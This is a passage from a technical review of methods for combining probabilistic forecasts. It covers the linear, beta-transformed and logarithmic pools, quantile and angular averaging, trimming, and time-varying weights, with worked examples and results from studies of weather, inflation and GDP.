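| Data | $c$ | $\alpha,\ \beta$ | Linear pool | Spread-adjusted | Beta-transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.78 | 1.49, 1.44 | −1.922 | −1.892 | −1.886 |
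| Temperature | 0.77 | 1.47, 1.47 | −2.010 | −1.961 | −1.960 |
| S&P 500 | 0.94 | 1.10, 1.08 | 3.469 | 3.470 | 3.470 |

In the simulation, the beta-transformed pool had a typical standard deviation of 1.57, about the size of the pooled mean's errors, and a PIT variance of 0.084. The corrected pools gave the best forecaster a weight of 0.45 or 0.46, down from 0.53 in the linear pool, probably because limiting disagreement among the forecasters matters less when the pool can offset the extra width.

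For temperature, the corrected pools were still slightly too wide, with PIT variances of 0.070 and 0.072, but less so than the linear pool. They scored almost the same as a method that jointly estimates the weights and one standard deviation shared by all members, which scored −1.963. That shared standard deviation was 1.57, which is 0.71 to 0.80 times the values of 1.96 to 2.21 found by fitting each member separately. These ratios are close to the fitted $c$ of 0.77.

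For stock returns, the linear pool was nearly calibrated, and the corrections raised its score by 0.001. A single model that combined one member's equation for the mean with the other's equation for the volatility scored 3.473, better than any of the pools. The scores are positive because daily returns, measured as fractions, have densities far above 1.

Wu and Griffin explain why the gains differ so much. Suppose we correct a pool with any smooth increasing map $\tau$ from the unit interval to itself, such as a beta CDF. At an outcome whose PIT is $u$, the log score changes by $\log\tau'(u)$. If the PIT values have density $\pi$, the expected change is

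$$\int_0^1\pi(u)\log\tau'(u)\,du=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau').$$

The last term is never negative and is zero only if $\tau'=\pi$. The best map is therefore the CDF of the PIT values, and the largest possible gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the PIT density from a uniform one. This maximum is 0.048 if the PIT values follow a beta distribution with both parameters at 1.5, and 0.003 if both are 1.1. The gains of the beta-transformed pool in the table were 0.036, 0.050 and 0.001. The temperature gain can slightly exceed the maximum because the method also refits the weights.

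### Weighting the sorted forecasts

Allen and colleagues recalibrate the members and combine them in one step. Their method applies to forecasts that consist of a finite sample of values, such as the separate runs of a weather model. It sorts each member's sample and gives a separate weight to each position in the order:

$$F(y)=\sum_j\sum_m w_{j,m}\,\mathbb 1\{x_{j,(m)}\le y\},$$

where $x_{j,(m)}$ is the $m$-th smallest value in member $j$'s sample and all the weights together sum to one. The linear pool is the case in which every value from the same member has the same weight.

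Suppose one member's sample for tomorrow's wind speed is 4, 6 and 8 metres per second. Replacing equal weights with 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 lowers the mean from 6 to 5.6 and raises the variance from 2.7 to 3.0. The same weights apply to the lowest, middle and highest values every day, so they correct a member that usually forecasts too much wind with too little spread.

Allen and colleagues show that the general form of this pool, $\sum_j w_j(x)f_j(x)$ with weights that vary across the outcome's range, can reproduce any continuous distribution with the same range as the members. Giving every member the weight function $f_0(x)/\sum_jf_j(x)$ reproduces the density $f_0$. A forecaster cannot use this formula to choose weights, because $f_0$ is unknown and changes from one occasion to the next.

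Even with this flexibility, the problem still has a single optimum. The pooled CDF is linear in the weights on every occasion, so choosing them by CRPS is still a convex quadratic programme, with one weight for every position instead of one for every member. By contrast, the spread-adjusted pool's log score is concave in the weights only for a fixed $c$, and fitting $c$ at the same time removes the guarantee of a single optimum.

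The test data are hourly wind speed forecasts from three models at the Swiss weather service, with 11, 21 and 51 runs, for 82 stations and up to 33 hours ahead. The weights are set separately for each station using two years of data, then tested on a third year. The order-statistic pool's CRPS was 10 to 18 per cent better than that of the linear pool with optimised weights, and 20 to 30 per cent better than that of the equal-weight pool.

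Much of this gain came from correcting the members, because the raw forecasts were too high and too narrow. The fitted weights were large on the lowest and highest runs and small in between. When Allen and colleagues repeated the test after a standard statistical correction of each model's mean and spread, the largest weights moved to the middle of each sample. This narrows the pool, as the theory of overdispersion suggests. The order-statistic pool was still about 10 per cent better than every other method, while the ordinary linear pool barely improved on the best single model.

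The method needs an order in which to sort the forecasts, so it does not extend directly to joint forecasts of several quantities, such as the wind at all 82 stations.

### Matching the distribution of past outcomes

A linear pool can also take its shape from past outcomes. In *Empirically-transformed Linear Opinion Pools*, Garratt, Henckel and Vahey (2022) merge random draws from all past pooled forecasts into one long-run forecast distribution. They then find the rank of each draw from a new pool in that distribution, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and replace the draw with the value that has the same rank in a smoothed distribution of past outcomes.

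If past forecasts and past outcomes are both normally distributed, the method just shifts and rescales each draw. Suppose past forecasts together follow $N(3,4)$ and past outcomes follow $N(2,2.25)$. A new draw of 5 is one standard deviation above the forecast mean, so it becomes $2+1.5=3.5$. If past outcomes are skewed, the corrected forecast becomes skewed too, even if every member is normal.

The method corrects differences between the long-run distributions of forecasts and outcomes, but pooling calibrated members makes the forecasts too wide without creating such a difference. In the two-signal example, the pool's mean has a variance of 0.5 and its average stated variance is 2.5, so its draws have a long-run variance of 3. The draws and the outcomes both have the long-run distribution $N(0,3)$. With a long record, the transformation would therefore leave the pool unchanged and still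 too wide. The same reasoning applies to Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation, yet Garratt and colleagues report that their method narrowed the forecasts and improved the CRPS there, which the steps they describe don't explain.

Their main application is forecasting US inflation with 28 small statistical models of inflation and the output gap, each fitted to the data available at the time. The evaluation covers 122 quarters from 1990 to mid-2020. The transformed pool's CRPS was 14 per cent lower than the equal-weight linear pool's at a horizon of one quarter and 33 per cent lower at four quarters. The transformed pool also beat the beta-transformed pool at every horizon.

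The error of the mean forecast fell by almost the same amounts, 13 and 34 per cent, so most of the improvement seems to come from moving the centre of the forecasts. The linear pool had forecast too much inflation, and too many outcomes fell in its lower tail. The transformed forecasts were also narrower for nearly the whole period and, until about 2005, clearly skewed towards high inflation.

Garratt and colleagues also run a simulation with a skewed outcome, in which their method's expected CRPS gain was about 10 to 15 per cent with records of 100 to 500 observations. The beta-transformed pool did less well, and in small samples it was no better than equal weights. However, the design favours their method because they reshape a normal outcome to match the distribution of US inflation while the forecasters still predict the original variable, which creates the kind of mismatch that their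 transformation removes.

### Corrections that change over time

A correction fitted once to the whole record removes the average calibration error, but a pool can be too wide in one period and too narrow in another. Wu and Griffin (2026) therefore update the map $\tau$ after every outcome, without changing the pool's weights. They use either the beta CDF, which has two parameters, or a spline. The spline divides the unit interval into four or five bins and fits a smooth curve through them, so it can correct a PIT histogram with several peaks, but it has 13 or 16 parameters.

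After each outcome, the parameters move a step in the direction that would have raised the latest log score. Part of each step fades over time and the rest is permanent. Since the right step size is unknown, Wu and Griffin run five versions, from one whose parameters never move to one whose parameters move quickly, and average them, weighting each by its recent performance.

These updates react only after the PIT values have changed. A second method adds an inner map, which a small neural network sets before the outcome arrives. The network takes as inputs eight features of the current forecast's shape, such as spread, skewness and tail length, each measured against its own history. If the pool suddenly widens because its members disagree, the correction can widen or narrow the forecast on the same day.

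Wu and Griffin's simulations compare these methods with a fixed map refit regularly to all past data. When the error in calibration was constant, the fixed map was best, and the updated maps scored 0.015 to 0.022 lower per period because they kept reacting to noise. When the spread of the members' forecasts switched between narrow and wide regimes, the updated beta map scored higher than the fixed one, by 0.091 without the neural network and 0.118 with it. In the first period after a switch to the wide regime, the version with the neural network gained about 0.2 over the uncorrected pool, while the gain without it stayed near zero for at least 30 periods.

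In a simulation where the linear pool was too wide, the uncorrected pool scored −1.191. The fixed beta map raised the score by 0.069, the updated one by 0.053, and the version with the neural network by 0.129.

The gains on real data were smaller. For monthly returns on nine currencies against the dollar from 1990 to 2020, the linear pool of 32 models was close to calibrated, and no method improved its log score significantly. The fixed spline lowered the score by about 0.04 a month for the Canadian dollar and the Norwegian krone.

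For quarterly US inflation from 1961 to 2014, a pool of four models failed three of the four tests of uniform PIT values, and every correction removed these failures. The fixed beta map raised the average log score by 0.032 and the updated one by 0.026, neither significantly. The updated beta map did significantly improve the 95 per cent interval forecasts, lowering their interval score (the interval's width plus a penalty for outcomes outside it) from 1.456 to 1.331. Over a shorter window of 100 quarters, the fixed beta map lowered the log score by 0.068 and the fixed spline lowered it by 0.133, while the updated maps changed it by 0.015 or less. Updating therefore protected the pool against an outdated correction but added little accuracy.

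Wu and Griffin also describe a 2024 method by van der Meer and colleagues, which updates the beta-transformed pool using CRPS. On wind power data, it outperformed the best fixed combination chosen in hindsight.

### Weather forecasts with little to correct

Baran and Lerch (2016), in *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, tested the spread-adjusted pool, the beta-transformed pool and the Bayesian beta mixture in four weather applications. These covered wind speed and precipitation, each forecast with an eight-run model for the western United States and an eleven-run model for Hungary. None of the three methods improved substantially on the linear pool. The largest dataset had 27,481 wind speed forecasts, so a shortage of data is unlikely to fully explain this result.

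Cunen and colleagues point out that Baran and Lerch combined distributions fitted to the same set of weather model runs. For wind speed, they combined a normal distribution truncated at zero with a log-normal distribution, and for precipitation they combined two other families. Because both members used the same runs, they differed mainly in shape and tails, not in their information about the weather. There was probably little disagreement between them, and so little excess width to remove.

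A rough calculation suggests that correcting the pool achieves little when its members' means are close. If two calibrated normal members have means that typically differ by a fifth of their standard deviation, the equally weighted linear pool has a variance about 1 per cent larger than theirs and an error variance about 1 per cent smaller. Even a perfect correction of the width would raise the expected log score by only 0.0001, compared with 0.07 in the two-signal example, where the means typically differ by a full standard deviation.

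Unlike Baran and Lerch's forecasts, the Swiss wind forecasts came from three separate weather models and were uncorrected in the main test. A gain of about 10 per cent remained after a simple correction of their mean and spread. That gain may reflect the different information in the three models, but it may also come partly from reducing errors that the correction missed.

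## Averaging quantiles or log densities instead

A forecaster can also avoid much of the linear pool's extra width by averaging quantiles or log densities instead of densities. If the members are normal, neither method adds width for differences between their means. This usually improves the forecast when the members are calibrated, though the forecast may still be too wide. It can make the forecast much worse when the members are overconfident.

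### Normal members

The quantile of a normal forecast at level $u$ is $\mu_i+\sigma_iz_u$, where $z_u$ is the quantile of $N(0,1)$. The weighted average over the members is

$$Q(u)=\sum_iw_i\mu_i+\Big(\sum_iw_i\sigma_i\Big)z_u ,$$

so the quantile average is normal, and its mean and standard deviation are the averages of the members' values.

The logarithmic pool averages log densities. For a normal member this is $-(y-\mu_i)^2/(2\sigma_i^2)$ plus a constant, and a weighted sum of such terms is again quadratic in $y$. The pool is therefore normal, with variance $\sigma_G^2$ and mean $\mu_G$ given by

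$$\frac1{\sigma_G^2}=\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad \mu_G=\sigma_G^2\sum_i\frac{w_i\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

The logarithmic pool averages the members' precisions (inverse variances), and its mean gives more weight to the more precise members. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, points out that this usually makes the pool's mean more accurate than an equal-weight average when the stated variances reflect real differences in accuracy.

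The table combines $N(0,1)$ with a second forecast of variance 4, at equal weights, and then moves the second forecast further away.

| Pool | Mean and variance, second forecast $N(3,4)$ | Mean and variance, second forecast $N(6,4)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.5 and 4.75 | 3 and 11.5 |
| Quantile average | 1.5 and 2.25 | 3 and 2.25 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.6 and 1.6 | 1.2 and 1.6 |

Only the linear pool widens as the members move apart. When the members are normal and all three methods use the same weights, the logarithmic pool is never wider than the quantile average, which is never wider than the linear pool.

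### Why the quantile average is narrower

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) proved that the quantile average has the same mean as the linear pool and a smaller variance, whatever the shapes of the members. To see why, draw a random level $u$ between 0 and 1 and look up every member's quantile at that level. The weighted average of these values is a draw from the quantile average. Picking one of them at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, gives a draw from the linear pool. The linear pool is therefore the quantile average plus noise, and its variance is larger by

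$$\int_0^1\sum_iw_i\big(Q_i(u)-Q(u)\big)^2du .$$

For $N(0,1)$ and $N(3,4)$ this integral is 2.5, the difference between 4.75 and 2.25 in the table.

Krüger extends the result from variances to the implied scores discussed earlier. By Proposition 4.2, the linear pool's implied score is at least as large as the quantile average's whenever the linear pool's score is a convex function of the outcome. This condition always holds for the CRPS. The proof first replaces draws from the linear pool with the less noisy draws from the quantile average, which cannot raise the expected value of a convex function. It then replaces the linear pool with the quantile average as the forecast for those draws, which cannot raise the expected score because the score is proper.

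### Sharper, but still underconfident

Under the CRPS, the implied score of a forecast is $\int_0^1(2u-1)Q(u)\,du$, which is linear in the quantiles, so the quantile average's implied score is the weighted average of its members' implied scores. Its actual CRPS, as noted earlier, is never worse than the weighted average of theirs, and is strictly better whenever the outcome falls between the members' quantiles over some range of levels. If the members are realistic, the quantile average must then score better than its implied score, which means it is underconfident, although it is at least as sharp as the linear pool (Krüger, Proposition 6.10).

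In the earlier example of two forecasters who each see one signal, the quantile average is $N\big(\tfrac{X_1+X_2}{2},2\big)$. Its implied CRPS is 0.798 and its actual CRPS is 0.695, a gap of 0.103. The linear pool has a larger gap, 0.179, and a slightly worse actual CRPS, 0.708.

A forecast is auto-calibrated if, among all the occasions on which the forecaster issues a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. This is a stricter requirement than being realistic. Under the same mild conditions, the quantile average of auto-calibrated members is never auto-calibrated (Krüger's Proposition 6.11). In Krüger's simulation with three equally good forecasters, the quantile average had an average variance of 3.5, below the linear pool's 4.17 but above the squared error of 2.83. With equal weights, the quantile average's CRPS was 0.01 or 0.02 better than the linear pool's in all three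 versions of the simulation.

The quantile average has a weaker guarantee under the log score. Its log score is never worse than the average of its members' log scores if the members differ only in where they are centred and the logarithm of their common density is concave, as it is for normal forecasts with equal variances. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, report that Lichtendahl and colleagues proved that this always holds, but the earlier example, in which the quantile average scores worse than both members, shows that it can fail.

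### Properties of the logarithmic pool

A logarithmic pool of normal densities always has one peak, however far apart their means are. The same is true of any members whose log densities are concave, because a weighted sum of concave functions is concave.

The logarithmic pool also gives the same result whether Bayesian updating happens before or after pooling. Suppose two forecasters put the probability of an event at 0.2 and 0.5, or odds of 1/4 and 1. The equal-weight logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, 1/2, which is a probability of 1/3. Both forecasters then see evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Updating the pool raises its odds to 2. Updating each forecast first gives odds of 1 and 4, whose geometric mean is also 2.

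With the linear pool, the order of pooling and updating matters. Pooling first gives a probability of 0.35, which the evidence raises to 0.68, while updating each forecast first and then averaging gives 0.65. The two results agree only if the weights change too. Bayes' rule raises the second forecaster's weight from 0.5 to 0.61, because that forecaster thought the evidence more likely than the first did.

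Statisticians call this property of the logarithmic pool external Bayesianity. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) shows that no other pool has it if the combined density at each point may depend, apart from rescaling, only on the members' densities at that point.

The main weakness of the logarithmic pool is the "veto". If one member gives a region zero density, the pool does too, whatever the others forecast. A thin tail has nearly the same effect. For example, $N(0,4)$ gives a probability of 13 per cent to an outcome more than 3 away from zero. When it is combined with $N(0,0.25)$ using equal weights, the probability is 7 per cent under the linear pool, 1.6 per cent under the quantile average, and about 1 in 80,000 under the logarithmic pool.

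### Weights that sum to more than one

The logarithmic pool of two identical forecasts is the same forecast. This is right if both forecasters used the same data, but too cautious if each had separate evidence. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity with independent errors of variance 1, and nothing else is known about it. Their readings $m_1$ and $m_2$ give the forecasts $N(m_1,1)$ and $N(m_2,1)$. The correct combination is the rescaled product of the two densities, $N\big(\tfrac{m_1+m_2}{2},\tfrac12\big)$, which is a logarithmic pool with a weight of one on each member.

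If the forecasters also share some information, multiplying their densities counts it twice. Koliander and colleagues therefore divide it out, using a density $f_0$ that represents what everyone knew at the start:

$$f(y)\ \propto\ f_0(y)^{\,1-\sum_iw_i}\ \prod_if_i(y)^{w_i}.$$

Adding the members' log densities, with a weight of one on each, is the correct rule if the forecasters' private observations are independent given the outcome. With other weights, the sum is correct for models in which everything is linear and normal.

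The two-signal example is such a model. The shared starting point is the long-run distribution $N(0,3)$, and the right weights are 2 on each forecaster, which makes the exponent of $f_0$ equal to −3. The combination then has precision $2\cdot\tfrac12+2\cdot\tfrac12-3\cdot\tfrac13=1$ and mean $X_1+X_2$, so it is $N(X_1+X_2,1)$, the forecast from both signals. The weights exceed one here because the signals are not independent given the outcome, and a high value of one makes a low value of the other more likely.

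Without $f_0$, the total weight scales the precision. Weights of 2/3 on each forecaster sum to 4/3, which reduces the variance from 2 to 1.5 and gives the forecast $N\big(\tfrac{X_1+X_2}{2},1.5\big)$. A total below one widens the pool and so can correct overconfident members. But if the total is not one, the pool is no longer guaranteed to score at least as well as the members' average, and it is worse than every member when the members are identical and correct.

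### Avoiding the normalising integral

The logarithmic pool's log score includes its normalising integral, which has a formula when the members are normal. For other members, the integral must be computed numerically for every past occasion each time the search tries new weights. This is manageable for a single quantity, where a grid of a few hundred points is enough, but the grid becomes too large when the forecast covers many quantities at once.

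Yao, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Locking and Quacking*, extend stacking to the logarithmic pool, which they call "locking", and replace the log score with the Hyvärinen score. For a single quantity this is

$$H(f,y)=2\,\frac{d^2}{dy^2}\log f(y)+\Big(\frac{d}{dy}\log f(y)\Big)^2,$$

where lower is better. Rescaling a density adds a constant to its logarithm, and the derivatives remove it, so the integral is not needed. The derivatives of the pool's log density are the weighted averages of the members' derivatives, which the forecaster calculates only once. The total score is then a convex quadratic function of the weights.

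Their test fits two models to 200 draws from a normal distribution. The first estimates the mean and assumes a variance of 1, and the second assumes a mean of 0 and estimates the variance. In one of the four settings, the true distribution is $N(4,3)$ and both models are wrong. The first fits roughly $N(4,1)$ and the second roughly $N(0,19)$. A logarithmic pool with a weight of 0.3 on the first model is about $N(3.6,3.0)$, which is close to the truth. Over 100 repetitions of each setting, locking was among the best of six methods in all four settings by log score on new data, although it had not been fitted to that score.

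Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the Hyvärinen score applies only to continuous outcomes and uses the data less efficiently than the log score when the integral is available. Drawing random values from the finished pool is also harder than for a linear pool.

The same paper proposes a superposition pool, or "quacking", borrowed from the way waves combine in quantum mechanics. For two members with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, its density is proportional to

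$$w_1f_1+w_2f_2+2\cos(\alpha)\sqrt{w_1w_2f_1f_2},$$

where $\alpha$ is an extra parameter, the phase difference. At $\alpha=90°$ the last term vanishes and leaves the linear pool. Smaller angles add density where the members overlap, and larger ones remove it. For $N(-2,1)$ and $N(2,1)$ at equal weights, the density at zero is 0.054 in the linear pool, 0.095 at $\alpha=0°$ and exactly zero at 180°. Yao and colleagues derive the derivatives needed to fit this pool but do not test its forecasts.

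### Trimming and central forecasts

A forecaster with many members and no record of their accuracy can control the width of the pool by leaving some members out. Jose and colleagues (2014) proposed two ways to do this. Exterior trimming drops the members furthest from the centre and averages the rest, which narrows the pool. Interior trimming drops the members nearest the centre, which widens it.

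Suppose five normal forecasts have variance 1 and means of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Their equal-weight linear pool has variance 3. Dropping the two outermost forecasts lowers the variance to 1.67, and dropping only the middle one raises it to 3.5. *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2020) also describes trimming each quantile separately, so that a team's forecast can count at the median but not in the tails.

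The median is the extreme case of exterior trimming. Taylor and Meng cite a result by Hora and colleagues (2013) that the median of the members' CDFs at each value gives the same distribution as the median of their quantiles at each level. If the members are calibrated, the median is still too wide, but less so than the linear pool. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions of US deaths from many research teams, started with a simple quantile average. It switched to the median in mid-July 2020 and to a weighted quantile average after mid-November 2021.

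For interval forecasts, the median and ordinary trimming treat the lower and upper bounds separately. *Probabilistic forecast aggregation with statistical depth* (Taylor, 2026) instead uses statistical depth, a measure of how central an item is within a set. One version gives all the weight to the deepest forecast. Krüger shows that this makes sense only if a forecaster believes, before seeing the outcome, that central forecasts are so much more accurate than the others that averaging several forecasts cannot make up the difference.

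### Averaging at an angle

On a plot of the members' CDFs, the linear pool averages vertically and the quantile average averages horizontally. Taylor and Meng average along sloping lines. For a chosen angle $\theta$, they draw a line that falls from left to right and find the point $(x_i,F_i(x_i))$ where it crosses each member's CDF. The weighted average of these points lies on the combined CDF:

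$$F_\theta\Big(\sum_iw_ix_i\Big)=\sum_iw_iF_i(x_i).$$

Sliding the line from left to right traces the whole curve. An angle of 0° gives the quantile average and 90° gives the linear pool. The slope depends on the units of the forecast, so Taylor and Meng first rescale the horizontal axis to unit length.

The mean is the same at every angle, and the CRPS is never worse than the weighted average of the members' CRPS values. At any angle below 90°, the variance is smaller than the linear pool's. If the members also share one symmetric, single-peaked shape and the same spread, the variance rises steadily with the angle. The combined density can still change very unevenly. When Taylor and Meng combine two normal forecasts whose means are three standard deviations apart, the density has two peaks only above about 85°, so they recommend trying angles over the full range.

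They suggest choosing the weights first, to get the mean right, and then the angle, to get the variance right. This works only if the correct variance lies between those of the quantile average and the linear pool. In the two-signal example, the quantile average's variance of 2 exceeds the error variance of 1.5, so the best angle is 0° and the method doesn't improve on the quantile average. If the forecasters were overconfident and reported variances of 1.2, the quantile average would have a variance of 1.2 and the linear pool 1.7 on average, and some angle in between would give the correct variance of 1.5.

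*Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* (2025) lets the slope vary along the curve by drawing the lines as rays from a few fixed points. This radial averaging can produce forecasts sharper than the quantile average, which averaging at a single angle cannot do when the members share a shape and spread.

### Evidence from simulations and real forecasts

Wallis compares the linear and logarithmic pools in a simulation where each outcome depends on the previous two. One forecaster sees only the latest value and the other only the one before it, and both report the correct normal distribution given what they see. In one design, the two forecasts have variances of 1.10 and 1.27, the linear pool 1.34 and the logarithmic pool 1.18. In tests on 150 forecasts, the linear pool was significantly worse than the ideal forecast in 55 per cent of simulations and the logarithmic pool in 25 per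 cent. The logarithmic pool also failed this test less often in two of the other three designs, and both pools always failed it in the third.

*Weights and Pools for a Norwegian Density Combination* (Bjørnland, Gerdrup and colleagues, 2010) combined 144 models of GDP growth and 84 of inflation at Norway's central bank, forecasting one to four quarters ahead from 1999 to 2008. The table gives average log scores with equal weights and with weights based on the models' past log scores.

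| Weights and pool | GDP, one quarter | GDP, four quarters | Inflation, one quarter | Inflation, four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, linear | −1.48 | −1.84 | −0.09 | −0.89 |
| Equal, logarithmic | −1.39 | −1.77 | 0.26 | −0.62 |
| Past scores, linear | −1.28 | −1.82 | 0.26 | −0.46 |
| Past scores, logarithmic | −1.22 | −1.76 | 0.38 | −0.39 |

They also tried weights based on the CRPS. Across three sets of weights, four horizons and two variables, the logarithmic pool beat the linear pool in all 24 comparisons. For inflation, its advantage was about 0.3 with equal weights but at most 0.12 with weights based on past log scores. Those weights went mostly to a few models, so there was probably less disagreement between models to widen the linear pool. Picking the model with the best past log score also beat the linear pool for inflation at every horizon, but not the logarithmic pool.

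The record covers only about 40 quarters, and Bjørnland and colleagues did not test whether the differences were significant. However, Wallis notes that the logarithmic pool also looked better calibrated in an earlier version of the study, where too few outcomes fell in the tails of the linear pool. Kascha and Ravazzolo found neither pool clearly better in their inflation forecasts.

Comparisons of the quantile average with the linear pool are more mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues found the quantile average better for surveys of professional economic forecasters, and Busetti (2017) found it better for quarterly growth and inflation. Wang and colleagues add that in Busetti's work the quantile average also beat the logarithmic pool when the members had large biases. Taylor and Meng list two studies of electricity prices that favoured the linear pool, a third that favoured the quantile average,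 and a study of wave heights that found little difference.

The clearest evidence for the linear pool comes from studies of experts who state their own uncertainty. Bamber and colleagues (2016), Colson and Cooke (2017) and Cooke (2022) examined expert judgements from many fields and found the linear pool noticeably more accurate than averaging quantiles, which they warn can produce forecasts that are too narrow.

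### Which members suit which pool

The two-signal example shows how overconfident the members must be before the linear pool is the better choice. Suppose both forecasters report the right mean but may misstate the variance, which should be 2. The quantile average and the logarithmic pool are identical here because the members' variances are equal. The entries are expected log scores at equal weights. In the last column, the logarithmic pool's weights need not sum to one.

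| Variance reported by each member | Linear pool | Quantile average or logarithmic pool | Logarithmic pool, best total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (calibrated) | −1.69 | −1.64 | −1.62 (total 4/3) |
| 1 | −1.67 | −1.67 | −1.62 (total 2/3) |
| 0.5 | −1.88 | −2.07 | −1.62 (total 1/3) |

When the members report a variance of 1, the linear pool has the right variance on average but performs only as well as the quantile average, which is too narrow. This is because the linear pool's variance still changes with the members' disagreement, which does not predict errors in this example. The linear pool is clearly better only when the members report a quarter of the correct variance.

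The linear pool is also the better choice for rival theories, as in the earlier example of $N(-2,1)$ and $N(2,1)$. The logarithmic pool suits members whose stated variances are reliable, since it gives the precise ones more influence. If a member is precise only because it is overconfident, the logarithmic pool gives it too much influence, and the quantile average is safer because it limits that member's effect to its weight in the average. The quantile average works only for a single continuous quantity, so for joint forecasts of several quantities, or for unordered categories, the choice is between the linear and logarithmic pools.

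## Weights that depend on the outcome or change over time

In any of these pools, a forecaster who gives each member one fixed weight assumes that the member is equally reliable for all outcomes and in every period. But one model may forecast ordinary days well and another the extremes, and the best model of one decade may be poor in the next. Aastveit and colleagues attribute such changes in ranking to structural shifts in the process that generates the data. Weights that vary with the outcome or over time can follow these differences, but there are many more of them to estimate, and usually no exact way to find the best ones.

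### A different weight for each region

A simulation in *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* draws half of its outcomes from $N(0,1)$ truncated to $[-2, 2]$ and the other half from $N(0,9)$ with everything between −2 and 2 removed. It combines the full $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,9)$ densities, so one member has the right shape in the centre and the other has the right shape in the tails.

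A linear pool cannot use both shapes. With a weight of about 0.01 on the narrow member, the pool puts the correct probability of one half between −2 and 2, but its density there is much too flat. A larger weight improves the shape but leaves too little probability in the tails. The best weight is about 0.13, which gives an expected log score of −2.49, compared with −2.45 for the true distribution.

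Fawcett, Kapetanios and colleagues (2014), in *Generalised Density Forecast Combinations*, let the weights differ between regions of the outcome. If $r(y)$ is the region that contains $y$, the piecewise version is

$$f(y)=\sum_i c_{i,r(y)}\,f_i(y),$$

with a separate coefficient $c_{i,r}$ for each member in each region.

The coefficients cannot be ordinary weights that sum to one in every region, because the area under the pool would then usually be wrong. In the example, suppose we use only the narrow member between −2 and 2 and only the wide one outside. The areas are 0.954 and 0.505, which add up to 1.46. The coefficients must instead satisfy

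$$\sum_i\sum_r c_{i,r}\int_r f_i(z)\,dz=1 .$$

In this example, multiplying the narrow member's density by 0.52 in the centre and the wide member's by 0.99 in the tails reproduces the true density exactly, with an area of one half in each region. When the members' densities change from one occasion to the next, these areas change too, and the forecaster has to rescale the pool each time so that it integrates to one.

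The forecaster must also choose the regions. Narrow regions can match the true density more closely, but each needs enough past outcomes to estimate its coefficients. In the simulation, the generalised pool had a log score of −3.05 when fitted to ten outcomes, the worst of the seven methods. With 1,000 outcomes it scored −2.47, better than the linear pool's −2.50.

### Weights that follow a hidden process

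If the best model changes over time, a forecaster can treat the weights as unknown quantities that drift and estimate their current values from the forecasts and outcomes so far. Billio, Casarin and colleagues (2012) do this in *Time-varying Combinations of Predictive Densities using Nonlinear Filtering*.

First, each member $k$ has a hidden number $x_{k,t}$ that follows a random walk, so its value in each period is the previous value plus normally distributed noise. These numbers can take any value, so they are easy to model but can't be used directly as weights.

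A logistic transform then turns them into positive weights that sum to one:

$$w_{k,t}=\frac{e^{x_{k,t}}}{\sum_j e^{x_{j,t}}} .$$

Two members whose hidden numbers are both 0 have equal weights. If the numbers drift to 0.5 and −0.5, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27.

The third step links the weights to the outcome. Let $\tilde y_{k,t}$ be a random draw from member $k$'s density. The model assumes that

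$$y_t=\sum_k w_{k,t}\,\tilde y_{k,t}+\text{normal noise}.$$

This averages draws, whereas the linear pool picks one member's draw at random. For independent draws from $N(-2,1)$ and $N(2,1)$ and known weights of one half, the combined forecast is $N(0,\,0.5+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. It has one peak, and the gap between the members doesn't widen it, although uncertainty about the weights would. In the earlier example of two forecasters who each see one signal, a noise variance of 0.5 gives the combined forecast the same mean as the pool and exactly the right variance for that mean, 1.5. Billio and colleagues also interpret the noise as a measure of how incomplete the set of models is.

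In an optional version with learning, a member's hidden number also falls when the member's recent squared errors rise. This version averages the errors over the last $\tau$ periods, giving each period $\lambda$ times the weight of the one after it.

No formula gives the distribution of the weights, so Billio and colleagues approximate it with a particle filter. Each particle is one guess at the current weights. The filter moves every particle by a random step, then gives more importance to those that predicted the new outcome well. When a few particles hold most of the importance, the filter draws a new set from the current one in proportion to importance.

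Suppose the members' draws are 1 and 3, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and there are two particles. One puts a weight of 0.2 on the second member and predicts 1.4. The other puts 0.8 on it and predicts 2.6. An outcome of 2.8 is about 47 times as likely under the second particle, so the estimated weight on the second member rises from 0.5 to 0.79.

In one of their simulations, the data follow one autoregression for 50 periods and another for the next 50, and both are among the members. The filter moved almost all the weight from the first to the second after the break. When three models had the same long-run mean and similar variances, the weights were still so uncertain after 100 periods that the filter could not pick out the true model.

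The main application forecasts quarterly US GDP growth and inflation from 1970 to 2009 with six models. The filter uses 1,000 particles for each of 1,000 sets of draws from the members.

| Method | GDP, log score | GDP, CRPS | Inflation, log score | Inflation, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | −1.185 | 0.445 | −0.376 | 0.196 |
| Linear pool, log score weights | −1.151 | 0.447 | −0.385 | 0.194 |
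| Time-varying weights | −1.129 | 0.328 | 0.252 | 0.120 |
| Time-varying weights with learning | −1.097 | 0.328 | 0.223 | 0.120 |

The combination with time-varying weights had a CRPS 26 per cent lower than the best single model's for GDP and 39 per cent lower for inflation. Learning added little. It raised the log score for GDP, but Billio and colleagues had chosen the learning settings ($\lambda=0.95$ and $\tau=9$) to minimise the error of those same forecasts. It slightly lowered the log score for inflation.

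They describe the uncertainty about the weights as "enormous", so it is hard to tell from the path of the average weights which model mattered when. The estimated noise was largest in the 1970s, the early 1980s and the financial crisis, when none of the six models did well. In a second application, to six-month forecasts of the S&P 500, a simple forecast based on the historical mean and variance had the larger weight in the early 1990s, and the weights later shifted towards a survey of professional forecasters.

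### Treating forecasts as data

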